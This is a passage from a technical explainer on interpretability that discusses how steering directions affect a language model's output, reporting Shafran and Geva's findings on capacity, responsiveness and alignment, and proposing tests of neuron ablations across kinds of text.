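The first factor, capacity, is how much the vector changes the model's output at all. In the example at the start of this section, a vector along the second coordinate has no capacity. The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If their total probability is P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50% but only 0.01 when P is 0.01%. Adding the same vector therefore affects *law* far less in a recipe than in a sentence where a legal term is plausible. The third factor, alignment, is negative if the vector makes other tokens more likely and the concept's tokens less likely.

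Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped 16,000 passages of web text by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each high or low for a difference-of-means direction. Compared with passages where all three were high, the direction's effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the direction could suppress its own concept.

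Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the space. These directions varied with the context. The difference of means had 26% more capacity than a linear probe and 90% more than a random direction, which is another reason to prefer it for computing rays. Restricting probes to high-capacity directions improved steering by a median of 17 to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered the median accuracy of concept detection from 93.8% to 90.4%.

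The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. Shafran and Geva computed it separately in eight neutral passages per concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to each other. In later layers, their average cosine was still below 0.2 for most of the models.

This alone could be misleading, because two directions at right angles can have the same effect. The researchers therefore applied each direction to another passage and measured its alignment there. Its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the passage's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

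A direction's estimated effect also depends on its position in the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", they estimated how much a *green* direction would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. The direction's capacity at the last token was more than three times its capacity at earlier tokens, but its alignment there was only 0.14. At the token "green", its alignment was 0.88, and its estimated effect was 3.2 times as large as at the last token.

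For a neuron-to-ray map, v can be a neuron's write vector. This vector is the same in every text, but J and the token probabilities vary, so a correct entry for what a neuron writes does not imply a constant effect on the model's output. However, the experiments mostly added directions where the concept was absent. Switching off *law* neurons in legal texts may give steadier results, because legal words are already likely there.

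### When one table has to serve every context

These studies differ widely in how many neurons or coordinates had to be changed to affect the output. In Llama, changing one neuron could change the answer to most questions about capitals, while in *Bag of Dims*, reversing the signs of fewer than about 200 coordinates had no effect. The results are not directly comparable, because Arora and colleagues changed neurons selected for a narrow task, and Nalagatla changed residual stream coordinates that represent a whole category of words. A *law* ray is closer to the second case, so a researcher should expect a long list of neurons, each with a weak effect. A ray for something as narrow as "the next word is a state capital" may need very few neurons.

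They also disagree about how consistent a neuron's role is. The "say a capital" neuron behaved similarly across questions, but all 50 questions were written in the same style. Shafran and Geva used varied passages and found that directions transferred poorly. A neuron may therefore have a consistent role in one kind of text but a different effect in others.

It makes sense to repeat the two-by-two test on several kinds of text and record each result beside the ray. Suppose switching off the *law* neurons has a specific effect of 0.35 on contracts, 0.30 on court reports and 0.02 on crime novels. If the model needs legal knowledge to predict the chosen words in all three, the average of 0.22 would hide the failure in fiction. The neurons may matter only for predicting formal legal language, or other neurons may compensate for them in novels. Testing for compensation in the novels and ablating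 the same neurons on formal texts unrelated to law would help decide between these explanations before anyone changes the label.
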